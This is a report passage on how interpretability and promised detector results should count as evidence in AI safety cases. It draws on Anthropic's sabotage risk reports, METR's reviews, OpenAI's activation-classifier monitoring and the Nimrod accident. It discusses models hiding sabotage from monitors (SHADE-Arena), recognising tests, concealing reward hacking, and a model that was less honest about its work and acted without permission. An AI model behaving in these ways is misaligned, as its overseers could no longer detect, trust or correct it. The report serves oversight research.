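Doubt about the method makes a clean result ten times weaker as evidence but only about halves the strength of a flag. A blind detector nearly always gives a clean result, so a clean result may only mean that the detector is blind. A flag is also evidence that the detector works, because a blind one seldom gives a flag. In the example, a flag raises the chance that the method works from 50% to 74%, while a clean result lowers it to about 48%.

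Researchers can also follow up a detection by using the flagged activations to look for the concealed behaviour. Suppose this succeeds for 60% of real flaws but only 1% of false alarms. After the original flag, the developer thinks it 68% likely that the model is concealing something. If the researchers then bring out the behaviour, that probability rises to 99%. After a clean result, they have no flagged activations to investigate. They can repeat the search or try another method, but they still have to show that the search would have found a flaw if there were one.

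A confirmed detection also needs only one flaw, whereas a clean result has to rule out all of them.

The same issue arises in evolutionary biology, where the philosopher Elliott Sober argues that finding a fossil of an intermediate form supports common ancestry far more than failing to find one counts against it. Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, objects that Sober has not answered the most serious challenge from the fossil record, so the size of the difference is open to dispute. In statistics, *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* explains that, under common default assumptions, evidence for a real effect accumulates much faster than evidence for no effect.

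Finding nothing can be strong evidence of absence when the search would almost certainly have found its target. Eder and Brössel describe a woman whose partner looks in the fridge for milk and finds none, which is good evidence that there isn't any. Interpretability researchers do not yet have a search that reliable for hidden goals. Their methods could therefore give developers a convincing reason to withhold a model well before they could provide a convincing reason to release one.

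### Confidence in a chain of claims

A safety case combines many claims, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how doubt builds up across them. (This is a separate paper from the RobotCorp case.) They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them. The claim they analysed was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They assigned illustrative confidence levels to three subclaims:

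- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day: 0.6
- Staff update the safety case within five days: 0.9
- The company takes the model offline within another day: 0.8

If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.43. If they depend on each other, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The upper limit is 0.6 because the three subclaims together can't be more probable than the least probable one.

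The argument also needs four side-claims. Barrett and colleagues included these and multiplied their confidence in all the claims together, which gave 0.2. They also added up all the doubts and subtracted the total from 1, which gives a lower limit that holds even if the claims are not independent. The result was below zero, so they treated it as zero.

By either method, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence for all seven together to reach 95%. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. They also point out that every added claim lowers the total, so a more thorough case can look worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors compensate by adjusting the figures by hand, which makes the result more subjective.

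Suppose one of seven such components is the claim that the model conceals nothing, and the other six are each at 99.3% confidence. The total confidence then depends heavily on the figure the developer enters for the concealment claim, based on a test it has only promised.

| State of the detector test | Confidence in the claim | Confidence in all seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not yet run | 90% | 86% |
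| Clean, with an even chance that the method is blind | 94.5% | 91% |
| Clean, and the method certainly works | 99.4% | 95% |

A developer that entered 99.4% in advance would appear to meet a 95% target with no new evidence. To justify 99.3%, it would have to get the clean result and reduce the chance of blindness to about 1%.

Assurance 2.0 helps guard against this mistake by having assessors judge evidence partly by how far it has moved their confidence in a claim, since high confidence may only reflect what they believed beforehand. A promised result adds nothing, whereas a clean result in the example adds 9.4 points if the method certainly works and 4.5 if there is an even chance that it can't detect the problem.

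### Where the numbers come from

Estimates for individual claims often require a forecast, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, for forecasts, with each copy playing a different expert. The copies gave probabilities, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the group was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters.

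They then asked about possible defeaters for the cyber safety case. The group put the chance that a model could scheme its way past fine-tuning at 19%, and every other defeater between 62% and 73%. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 5 points for the scheming estimate. This consistency is useful to a reviewer who wants to reproduce the procedure, but the 19% could still be wrong, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake and there is no set of settled questions about hidden scheming to test them on.

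Safety engineers are generally wary of such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the totals only to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help. The arithmetic is still useful for exposing errors. It shows that a promised test cannot change the 90% in the example, even if that figure is doubtful.

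### Independent lines of argument

A developer that cannot strengthen the weakest link in a chain of claims may be able to add a second argument for the same conclusion. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. If there is a 5% chance that a single mistake ruins both, that chance falls to about 95%. Dependence therefore reduces the benefit of a second argument, although it can help a chain, because claims that tend to be true together are more likely to all be true.

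Suppose two detectors each have an even chance of being blind, and both return clean results. The second result raises confidence from 94.5% to 97% if the causes of blindness are unrelated, but only to 94.7% if the same cause would blind both. Barrett and colleagues point out that further evidence adds most when, given the evidence already in hand, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Their example is monitoring for new cyberattacks through both criminals' online chat groups and reports shared between companies' security teams. The two sources strengthen each other to the extent that each picks up attacks the other misses.

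They suggest that high confidence might be easier to reach with diverse arguments of this kind than with their seven-part chain. A second argument that rests on a promised result adds no confidence until the result exists.

The conclusion of an argument can also be true even if the argument fails. The 0.2 in the cyberattack example is the chance that every step of one argument holds, so it does not mean the company has an 80% chance of being too slow. Suppose the company would still act in time in half of the cases where the argument fails, perhaps because the attack is obvious and staff skip the formal procedure. The chance that it acts in time would then be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

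Assessors using Assurance 2.0 record this difference. If a doubt about a claim (a "defeater") is justified or remains unsettled, they normally mark the claim "unsupported", along with every claim above it that depends on it. They mark a claim "false" only when the defeater directly contradicts it. A developer whose detector turns out to be unable to detect concealment has lost its argument that the model conceals nothing, but it has not learned that the model is concealing something. Its confidence therefore returns to 90%, unless the detector's failure is itself a sign of concealment.

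## How developers' risk reports use interpretability

A developer that included a promised detector result in a risk assessment would claim more confidence than its evidence supports. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published assessments mostly avoid this mistake because they put little weight on any kind of interpretability. Anthropic's first sabotage report, from 2025, barely used it. By early 2026, interpretability was one of several kinds of evidence in Anthropic's assessments, and by August OpenAI was using classifiers that read activations to monitor its models as they ran.

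### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In October 2025, Anthropic released a report of about 60 pages on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The report was a rehearsal for the kind of document that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would require for models above a certain capability threshold. Opus 4 was below that threshold.

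In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that the model met a level fixed in advance. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2025) added that in other industries the term implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

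The report makes three general claims about Opus 4 and applies them to nine ways sabotage might begin, such as tampering with safety research or stealing the model's own weights.

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | Role of internals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Test results, everyday errors, similarity to earlier models | A fallback that Anthropic would have wanted more of if it had not already released similar models |
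| 2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Three tests of sabotage skills, similarity to earlier models | None |
| 3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next | An audit before release and monitoring afterwards | Not used "in any significant way" |

The audit behind claim 3 included well over a dozen behavioural tests and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. Anthropic hoped to use interpretability more in later audits. It expected such tools to give firmer assurance that a model was not deliberately undermining its tests, a risk it thought would become harder to rule out as models improved.

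Anthropic's remarks about future tools are promissory evidence, but all three claims would have the same support without them.

### How inability took the place of interpretability

Claim 3 concerns what the model is disposed to do. Most of its evidence comes from behaviour, which a model that recognised tests could fake. Anthropic's main answer was claim 2. Anthropic did not think Opus 4 was reliable enough to behave well across hundreds of simulated environments, and in monitored use, without ever leaving a sign that it was faking.

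SHADE-Arena, one of the tests behind claim 2, gives a model a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and the model has to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could write out its reasoning first, it was completely incapable of keeping the side task out of that reasoning. Anthropic was not highly confident that these tests had drawn out the model's full ability, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the scores.

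The case for trusting Opus 4 therefore depended on an inability argument, which stops working as models improve. Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of the checks it had used. Before finishing the report, it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which it decided the report did not cover. Both recognised tests more often than Opus 4 did, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable.

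Opus 4 showed clear written signs of recognising a test in about 5% of its conversations with an automated auditor. Anthropic saw no significant change in behaviour in those conversations and counted this as slight extra reassurance.

The report did cover Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update. To justify this, Anthropic listed the claims its argument depended on that a new model could invalidate, and checked each one. One claim was that the audit's methods could identify dangerous goals in a model of this ability. For Opus 4.1, the stated support was that experiments with model organisms had been encouraging and that no new concerns had come up. Anthropic had run only two such exercises. Interpretability could be most useful to a case like this in supporting claims like this one, which the argument depends on and which have real but limited evidence.

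### What the reviewers doubted

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report before publication. According to Bowman, the Anthropic team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low, and listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, many of which Anthropic then dealt with.

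One of METR's minor criticisms is central to judging promissory evidence. METR found it unclear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Claim 2, for example, had three kinds of support, and METR wanted Anthropic to specify which mattered more.

METR had more serious doubts about claims 2 and 3. It accepted that Opus 4 would struggle to hide its reasoning during a complex task. But reinforcement learning might teach a model simply not to write about its bad goals, which need not be complex. The model might learn to recognise tests in the same way. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, and thought Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out that test recognition had compromised its audit. METR still considered this unlikely, given the limited abilities of Opus 4 and experience with earlier models.

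METR also thought Anthropic might be giving the model organisms too much weight. Auditors had found the planted behaviours, but those behaviours were broad, common, easy to trigger and surprising. In METR's view, the results "do little to address the risk of failing to catch subtle misaligned behaviors".

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about reward hacking. Anthropic had observed that the model's cheating in code and its mentions of cheating in its written reasoning declined at the same rate during training. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to conceal its cheating, the mentions would have declined faster. METR did not think it was obvious what the relative rates should be. Both measurements also count only detected cheating, so neither measures how much went unnoticed. A reliable probe for the intention to cheat might have settled the disagreement, but none was available.

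The review also uncovered a problem with the written reasoning. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that it might not have been. The company blamed internal miscommunication, revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from this kind of training for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

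This discovery is relevant to interpretability because the model's written reasoning was the closest the pilot report came to evidence from inside the model. The value of that reasoning as evidence depends on the assumption that training has not taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text. The company's staff had been wrong about whether this was true, and they found out only because an outsider asked.

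METR had unusually good access. It saw the unredacted report and could question employees directly, though before publishing it interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers for misrepresentation. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information before publication and asked for no changes.

METR did not recommend any interpretability work, although several of its doubts were about what the model might be thinking but not writing down. It suggested keeping better records of incidents, testing Anthropic's monitors on model organisms or known incidents, and measuring how well models can distinguish tests from real use. METR evidently did not see the lack of interpretability as a critical gap in the case for Opus 4.

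Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with both reviews, though they did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Anthropic later trained three models to be overt saboteurs, to test whether its audits would catch a model trying to sabotage the company. That is a sensible start, though METR's main worry was about much subtler models.

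### The plan that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic originally planned a different document, which Bowman described as three largely independent arguments, each of which would show that the model was safe. The first would show that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage. The second would use alignment evaluations, and perhaps interpretability, to show that the model did not intend to commit any. The third would show that the company would notice an attempt and stop it in time.

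None of these arguments was strong enough by itself. Bowman said that current models could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was monitoring them, which weakened the argument from capability. The argument from control failed because no leading developer had built all the necessary monitoring infrastructure. The argument from alignment almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but Anthropic could not rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation pushed a model out of its normal character and led it to do damage.

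To address this last difficulty, interpretability tools would have to detect bad goals while the model is in use. If researchers could inspect a model before release and show that it had no lasting secret goal, they would answer the worry about hidden intentions, which Bowman considered the lesser problem. But a bad goal could still arise within one unusual conversation. Grosse's sketch proposes an alarm that would run during use, though many discussions of interpretability concentrate on inspecting the model beforehand.

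The team combined a few dozen smaller claims into a separate argument for each of the nine pathways. The work took about six months, and much of it was asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model did something strange, such as who would see it and whom they would tell. The team found that the arguments for two or three of the pathways depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking.

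Bowman also said the exercise had shown how an interpretability method that Anthropic "hadn't been prioritizing" could make part of the case much stronger, though he did not name the method. A research case can produce this kind of finding, which identifies the node a method would support and gives a reason to fund the method.

However, only one of the ten possible improvements listed in the report mentions model internals. It suggests steering as one way to adjust how cautiously a model behaves in tests of its sabotage skills. Anthropic estimated that automatic monitoring of most internal use, with the power to intervene, could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, and that monitoring tools for experimental agents could cut it by as much as half. These rough estimates suggest that Anthropic saw more to gain in 2025 from closing ordinary gaps in its monitoring than from looking inside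 the model.

### Interpretability as one kind of evidence among four

Anthropic published its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it and set out its four general claims. The first is that any model Anthropic trains in the near future with its current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals. The second is that Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of danger. The assessment drew on four kinds of evidence:

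- simulated scenarios
- interpretability investigations
- monitoring of pilot use inside and outside the company
- testing by outside organisations

Interpretability had therefore gone from promised evidence to supporting evidence, as Anthropic had hoped in the pilot report. In a summary of its review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, with some exceptions.

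How much weaker the second claim would be without interpretability depends on how strong the other evidence is. Suppose a reviewer starts out 90% confident that the model has no dangerous goals, which is odds of 9 to 1, and that the four kinds of evidence are independent, with a clean result from each doubling the odds. (In the earlier example, a clean result from a detector with an even chance of being blind multiplied the odds by 1.9.) But if the model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, the simulated scenarios and the outside tests add nothing.

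| Situation | Confidence with interpretability | Confidence without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four kinds of evidence count | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| The model recognises tests, so only interpretability and monitoring count | 97.3% | 94.7% |

If the company needed 95% confidence, interpretability would be supporting evidence in the first row but load-bearing in the second. A piece of evidence can therefore change roles from one model to the next, even if the new report describes it in the same words.

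Doubling the odds may also overstate the evidence. The mixed results from steering Opus 4.6 help researchers understand the model, but they aren't a clean result from a detector known to work.

The first claim is also partly a forecast, because it covers models that Anthropic had not yet trained. If it rests partly on audits that found no problems in earlier models, it could be wrong about any kind of problem those audits could not detect. Citing it next to a new audit would then count some of the same evidence twice.

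Anthropic's 2026 documents also have weaknesses unrelated to model internals, which better interpretability would not fix. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of a broader risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. The reviewers had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but they objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, which could also contribute to the danger.

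### OpenAI's use of activations as an alarm

OpenAI has used model internals for a different purpose. Soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

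According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring works in stages:

1. Activation classifiers, which are probes in the sense used here, inspect the model at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. When they detect a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
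3. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light.
4. Staff receive likely violations of critical security boundaries. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI applied this system to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the system to every use of Astra with tools. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

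Developers can use these classifiers without waiting for a breakthrough. The classifiers run on the model while it is working, so they could also catch a bad goal that arises within a single conversation. They also limit how much the whole system can catch, because they come first and the investigators examine only the episodes that reach them. If the classifiers catch 80% of harmful episodes and the investigators confirm 95% of those, the system catches 76%. Even perfect investigators could raise that only to 80%, unless episodes also reached them by another route.

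A safety case that relied on this monitoring would therefore need a measurement of how often the classifiers detect realistic examples of the harm, because fast alerts and complete coverage do not make up for harm that the classifiers miss.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. It doubted that safety cases for AI could easily be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

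OpenAI's technical guidelines cover three areas. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first as alignment training, which includes cleaning up training data so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. The others are containment, which keeps the model inside its test environment, and monitoring, which can detect harmful actions and automatically pause a training run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

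The proposal is most specific about who may stop a training run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second team member must look for flaws in the safety case, independently estimate the risk, and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff later find a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause every affected run.

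This last rule ties the decision to a defeater. A developer that applied the rule to interpretability would have to pause training if it learned that its classifiers had stopped working on the current model.

At the end of September, OpenAI was still introducing these practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced by 18 November. The company had also cut its frontier training off from the live internet and begun monitoring frontier models in most internal and external uses. The evidence about alignment was less complete, and OpenAI wrote that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore relied heavily on security and sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach and do.

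OpenAI has therefore arranged its training so that safety does not depend on knowing what the model intends. This is a sound response to missing evidence, because a sandbox can contain a model whether or not a detector for bad intentions works. The arrangement is harder to maintain after training. OpenAI writes that alignment and other controls become increasingly important as models gain broader access. The safety case must then rely more on evidence about the model's goals, and the model's ability to recognise tests affects much of that evidence.

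*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) lists OpenAI's proposed alignment measurements, including tests on stored examples, worst-case stress tests and tracking how often a model recognises or games its evaluations. None of these requires access to activations. The Indian Express reports that developers should also set blocking thresholds for how often models recognise tests.

A threshold like this would give a developer a clear reason to stop, but much depends on what it measures. If developers count only what a model writes, a model could pass by no longer mentioning its suspicions, and Heidari and colleagues' results suggest this is a practical concern.

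The blogger thought OpenAI's full list would greatly improve on current practice but would not be enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He most wanted OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intended or attempted something harmful, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model held back for strategic reasons. Attempts usually leave records, but an intention that a model abandons without writing about it would leave a trace only in its activations. A developer would therefore need working interpretability to follow his rule completely.

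Ordinary tests can still provide strong reasons not to release a model. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI did not need to find the cause inside the model to make that decision. Interpretability would have more to add when a model passes such tests and the developer has to decide whether to believe the result.

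### Targets for evidence that does not exist yet

In 2025, Dario Amodei set a target for interpretability to be able to detect most problems in models by 2027. Since then, Anthropic has gone from using almost no interpretability in its audit of Opus 4 to using it routinely in its assessment of Opus 4.6. Showing that interpretability can detect most problems is much harder than showing that its use has grown, because it requires knowing how many problems there are, including any that every method missed.

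Researchers can count the problems in a model if they planted them. The best success rate in AuditBench was 58%, which is "most" in the literal sense of more than half, but it came from a tool that did not read the model's internals.

Reaching the target would also leave considerable doubt about any particular model. Suppose an interpretability method catches 60% of models that conceal something and flags 5% of honest ones. If a developer were 90% confident that a model is honest, a clean result would raise that confidence to 95.5%, and a flag would lower it to 43%. The method would be valuable, especially for deciding what to investigate, but a safety case that depended on it alone could not reach the levels of confidence discussed earlier.

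InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They gave no dates. Each demonstration would permit only the next step, as with staged licences for nuclear reactors.

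For the first level, OpenAI suggests focusing on monitorability, which it defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It suggests this because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A developer could meet a requirement based on that definition without using interpretability. If written reasoning later became less informative, developers would need other evidence, and activations are an obvious source. Requiring developers to show that evidence before passing the next level would then prevent them from going ahead on a promise to produce it later.

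The proposal leaves open who would enforce the levels and what part governments would play. It also needs a way to tell when a model has reached a level. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

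## Standards for judging a promise of evidence

Before a promised result exists, a reviewer can still examine what the developer has undertaken to show, by when, and what it will do if the method fails. Published standards for safety cases offer some help with this. An example from British military aviation shows why reviewers need that help, since people approved a safety case while much of the work was unfinished.

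### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the loss and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

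BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had already written a safety case for the aircraft. The work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's summary, which a training firm reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the critical fire hazard, H73, was in both.

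A draft safety case normally has open hazards, which amount to a promise that somebody will finish the analysis. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for "further work". Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave its customer the misleading impression that the task was complete, and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ, which also attended, got the same impression.

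In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the base that flew the Nimrods had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. If they were already sure of the answer, they would have seen unfinished analysis as a formality. An AI developer that expects a clean result from a promised test can easily make the same mistake.

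### What a test measured and why it is useful

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote *Assurance 2.0* (2020) partly because they had seen existing methods struggle with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their approach separates two claims that people often combine, one about what a test measured and one about why that measurement is useful for the claim it is meant to support.

A developer might find that a probe flags 95% of staged deceptive answers. To use this result in a safety case against sabotage, the developer also has to argue that the probe would flag real deceptive planning by this model in ordinary use. A promise to "run interpretability tests before release" commits the developer only to the measurement, so the developer could keep the promise and still have nothing to support its claim.

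Assurance 2.0 also has analysts search for defeaters, to counter the tendency to notice only what supports the case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes two techniques for this. A counterclaim states the opposite of a claim in the case, and a counter-case argues for that opposite in full. The counterclaim for Grosse's feature monitor would be that the model can carry out sabotage without activating any monitored feature. A team could write the strongest counter-case before anyone has built the monitor, and use it to decide which tests the monitor must pass.

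Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company in the search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They also suggest prioritizing defeaters by how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to settle.

Counting resolved defeaters is a poor way to judge a promise of evidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such count, Baconian probability, written *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters in the argument and *x* is the number resolved. The measure does not specify how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If the Nimrod's hazards had been counted as defeaters, its safety case would have scored about 60|100 with the fatal hazard still unresolved.

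Assurance 2.0 uses the term "residual perspective" for the doubts that remain at the end. Somebody has to accept these doubts before the safety case is complete. That is workable when the doubt is small and the argument otherwise holds. But if the argument depends on a node that is promissory, accepting the doubt means releasing the system without the argument. An executive may still choose to do that, and the record should then state plainly that the company released the model without the evidence.

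### Practicality, maximum strength and scalability

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates individual safety arguments as weak, moderate or strong in three respects.

Practicality is how close an argument is to being usable. A weak rating means the argument needs a kind of research breakthrough that the field has not yet seen. A moderate rating means it needs the kind of advances that researchers have been making steadily. A strong rating means a leading company could do the remaining work within a year.

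Maximum strength is how much an argument could establish at its best. A strong argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own. A moderate one could do so in combination with other arguments, while a weak one only supplements them.

Scalability is how capable AI systems can become before the argument stops applying. Arguments rated strong on scalability still work for systems whose output people cannot reliably evaluate.

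| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Other models monitor inputs and outputs | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Monitors read the model's written reasoning for dangerous plans | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Interpretability tools detect dangerous plans | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
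| Interpretability tools show that the model is not faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Developers pass testbeds that outsiders set | Strong | Moderate | Strong |

None of the 16 arguments in the paper gets the highest rating in all three respects. The ratings are four people's judgments from March 2024 and are not entirely consistent. For example, the practicality of interpretability that detects dangerous plans is "weak" in the heading and "weak - moderate" in the text below it.

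Interpretability is tempting to promise as evidence because its maximum strength is rated high and its practicality low. The high rating describes a method that nobody has, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. They say the argument could be strong in principle, but it has to establish that no dangerous reasoning is happening anywhere in the model, and the tools may be too coarse to detect it. A developer who cites the maximum strength of a promised method is therefore forecasting how well it will work.

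Reviewers also need to rate each claim separately, because a single rating for "interpretability" would hide differences in progress between claims. OpenAI's activation classifiers show that simple monitoring of internals has become highly practical by the definition above, but nobody has made comparable progress toward showing that a clean record from such monitors rules out dangerous plans.

A testbed is a problem that evaluators build to test whether a developer can solve it. In one example, evaluators train two models, one of which misbehaves on a narrow set of inputs. The developer has to identify that model by examining the internals of both, using only inputs on which they behave the same. Clymer and colleagues think that such tests need careful design but no fundamental research. Auditing games have since put the idea into practice. Testbeds get only a moderate rating for strength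 because they have the same weakness as any planted flaw.

### Declaring assumptions and justifying them

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter rule. Regulators would require AI developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, with a justification for each, unless publication would be dangerous. Independent experts would review the justifications. Development would have to stop if the developer supplied no list of assumptions or the experts found the justifications inadequate.

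They name three assumptions behind tests of an existing model: that the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have elicited the model's full ability. All three may be justifiable when the worry is human misuse, because evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers. For a model acting on its own, they see no current way to justify the assumption about full ability. Such a model might also find ways to cause harm that no person would think of.

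Forecasts about future models rest on seven more assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough to act on them. Developers could earn some trust by making accurate forecasts over several generations of models, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that few generations may remain before models become dangerous.

Their proposal concerns tests of capability, but it applies easily to promised interpretability. A plan to justify an assumption later is not a justification, so their rule would stop development if the safety case depended on a promissory node. They also distinguish running a test from relying on it. Evaluators should probably run useful tests even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but developers should not then use the results to argue that a system is safe. Developers could treat promising interpretability methods the same way, using them to look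 for problems long before anyone counts finding none as evidence of safety.

British military aviation has a similar rule. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, gives an example in which written orders tell aircrew how to avoid hazards. Those orders are adequate only if somebody has identified all the credible hazards. The manual allows this assumption, provided that another part of the safety case justifies it.

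The hard part of applying Barnett and Thiergart's rule is deciding what counts as adequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", but they don't give a number. Because doubts add up across a chain of claims, experts who applied the rule strictly might pass hardly any safety case for an advanced model. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept that result as a reason to stop.

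### Seven questions for a promissory node

None of these standards was designed for evidence that does not exist yet. The following list is this report's own, and draws on all of them:

1. What exactly would the evidence show?
2. How far has anyone demonstrated the method?
3. What result would count as failure?
4. By when will the developer have the result?
5. What happens to the decision if the method fails?
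6. Has anyone trained the model against the measure?
7. Who checks?

Making a claim more precise often means weakening it. In the military manual's example, the first claim is that all aircrew are qualified. This cannot be true of a unit that trains people, so the revised claim is that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor. A developer could similarly replace "the monitor detects sabotage" with "the monitor detects at least 80% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team stages". Barrett and colleagues describe the general choice between a strong claim held with low confidence and a weaker claim held with higher confidence.

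A date lets people notice when a promise is overdue. The Nimrod's "further work" did not allow this. American reactor licensing required a schedule for unfinished research. According to the military manual, each piece of evidence should also have an owner who knows that they are responsible for it and can report when it turns out to be weak.

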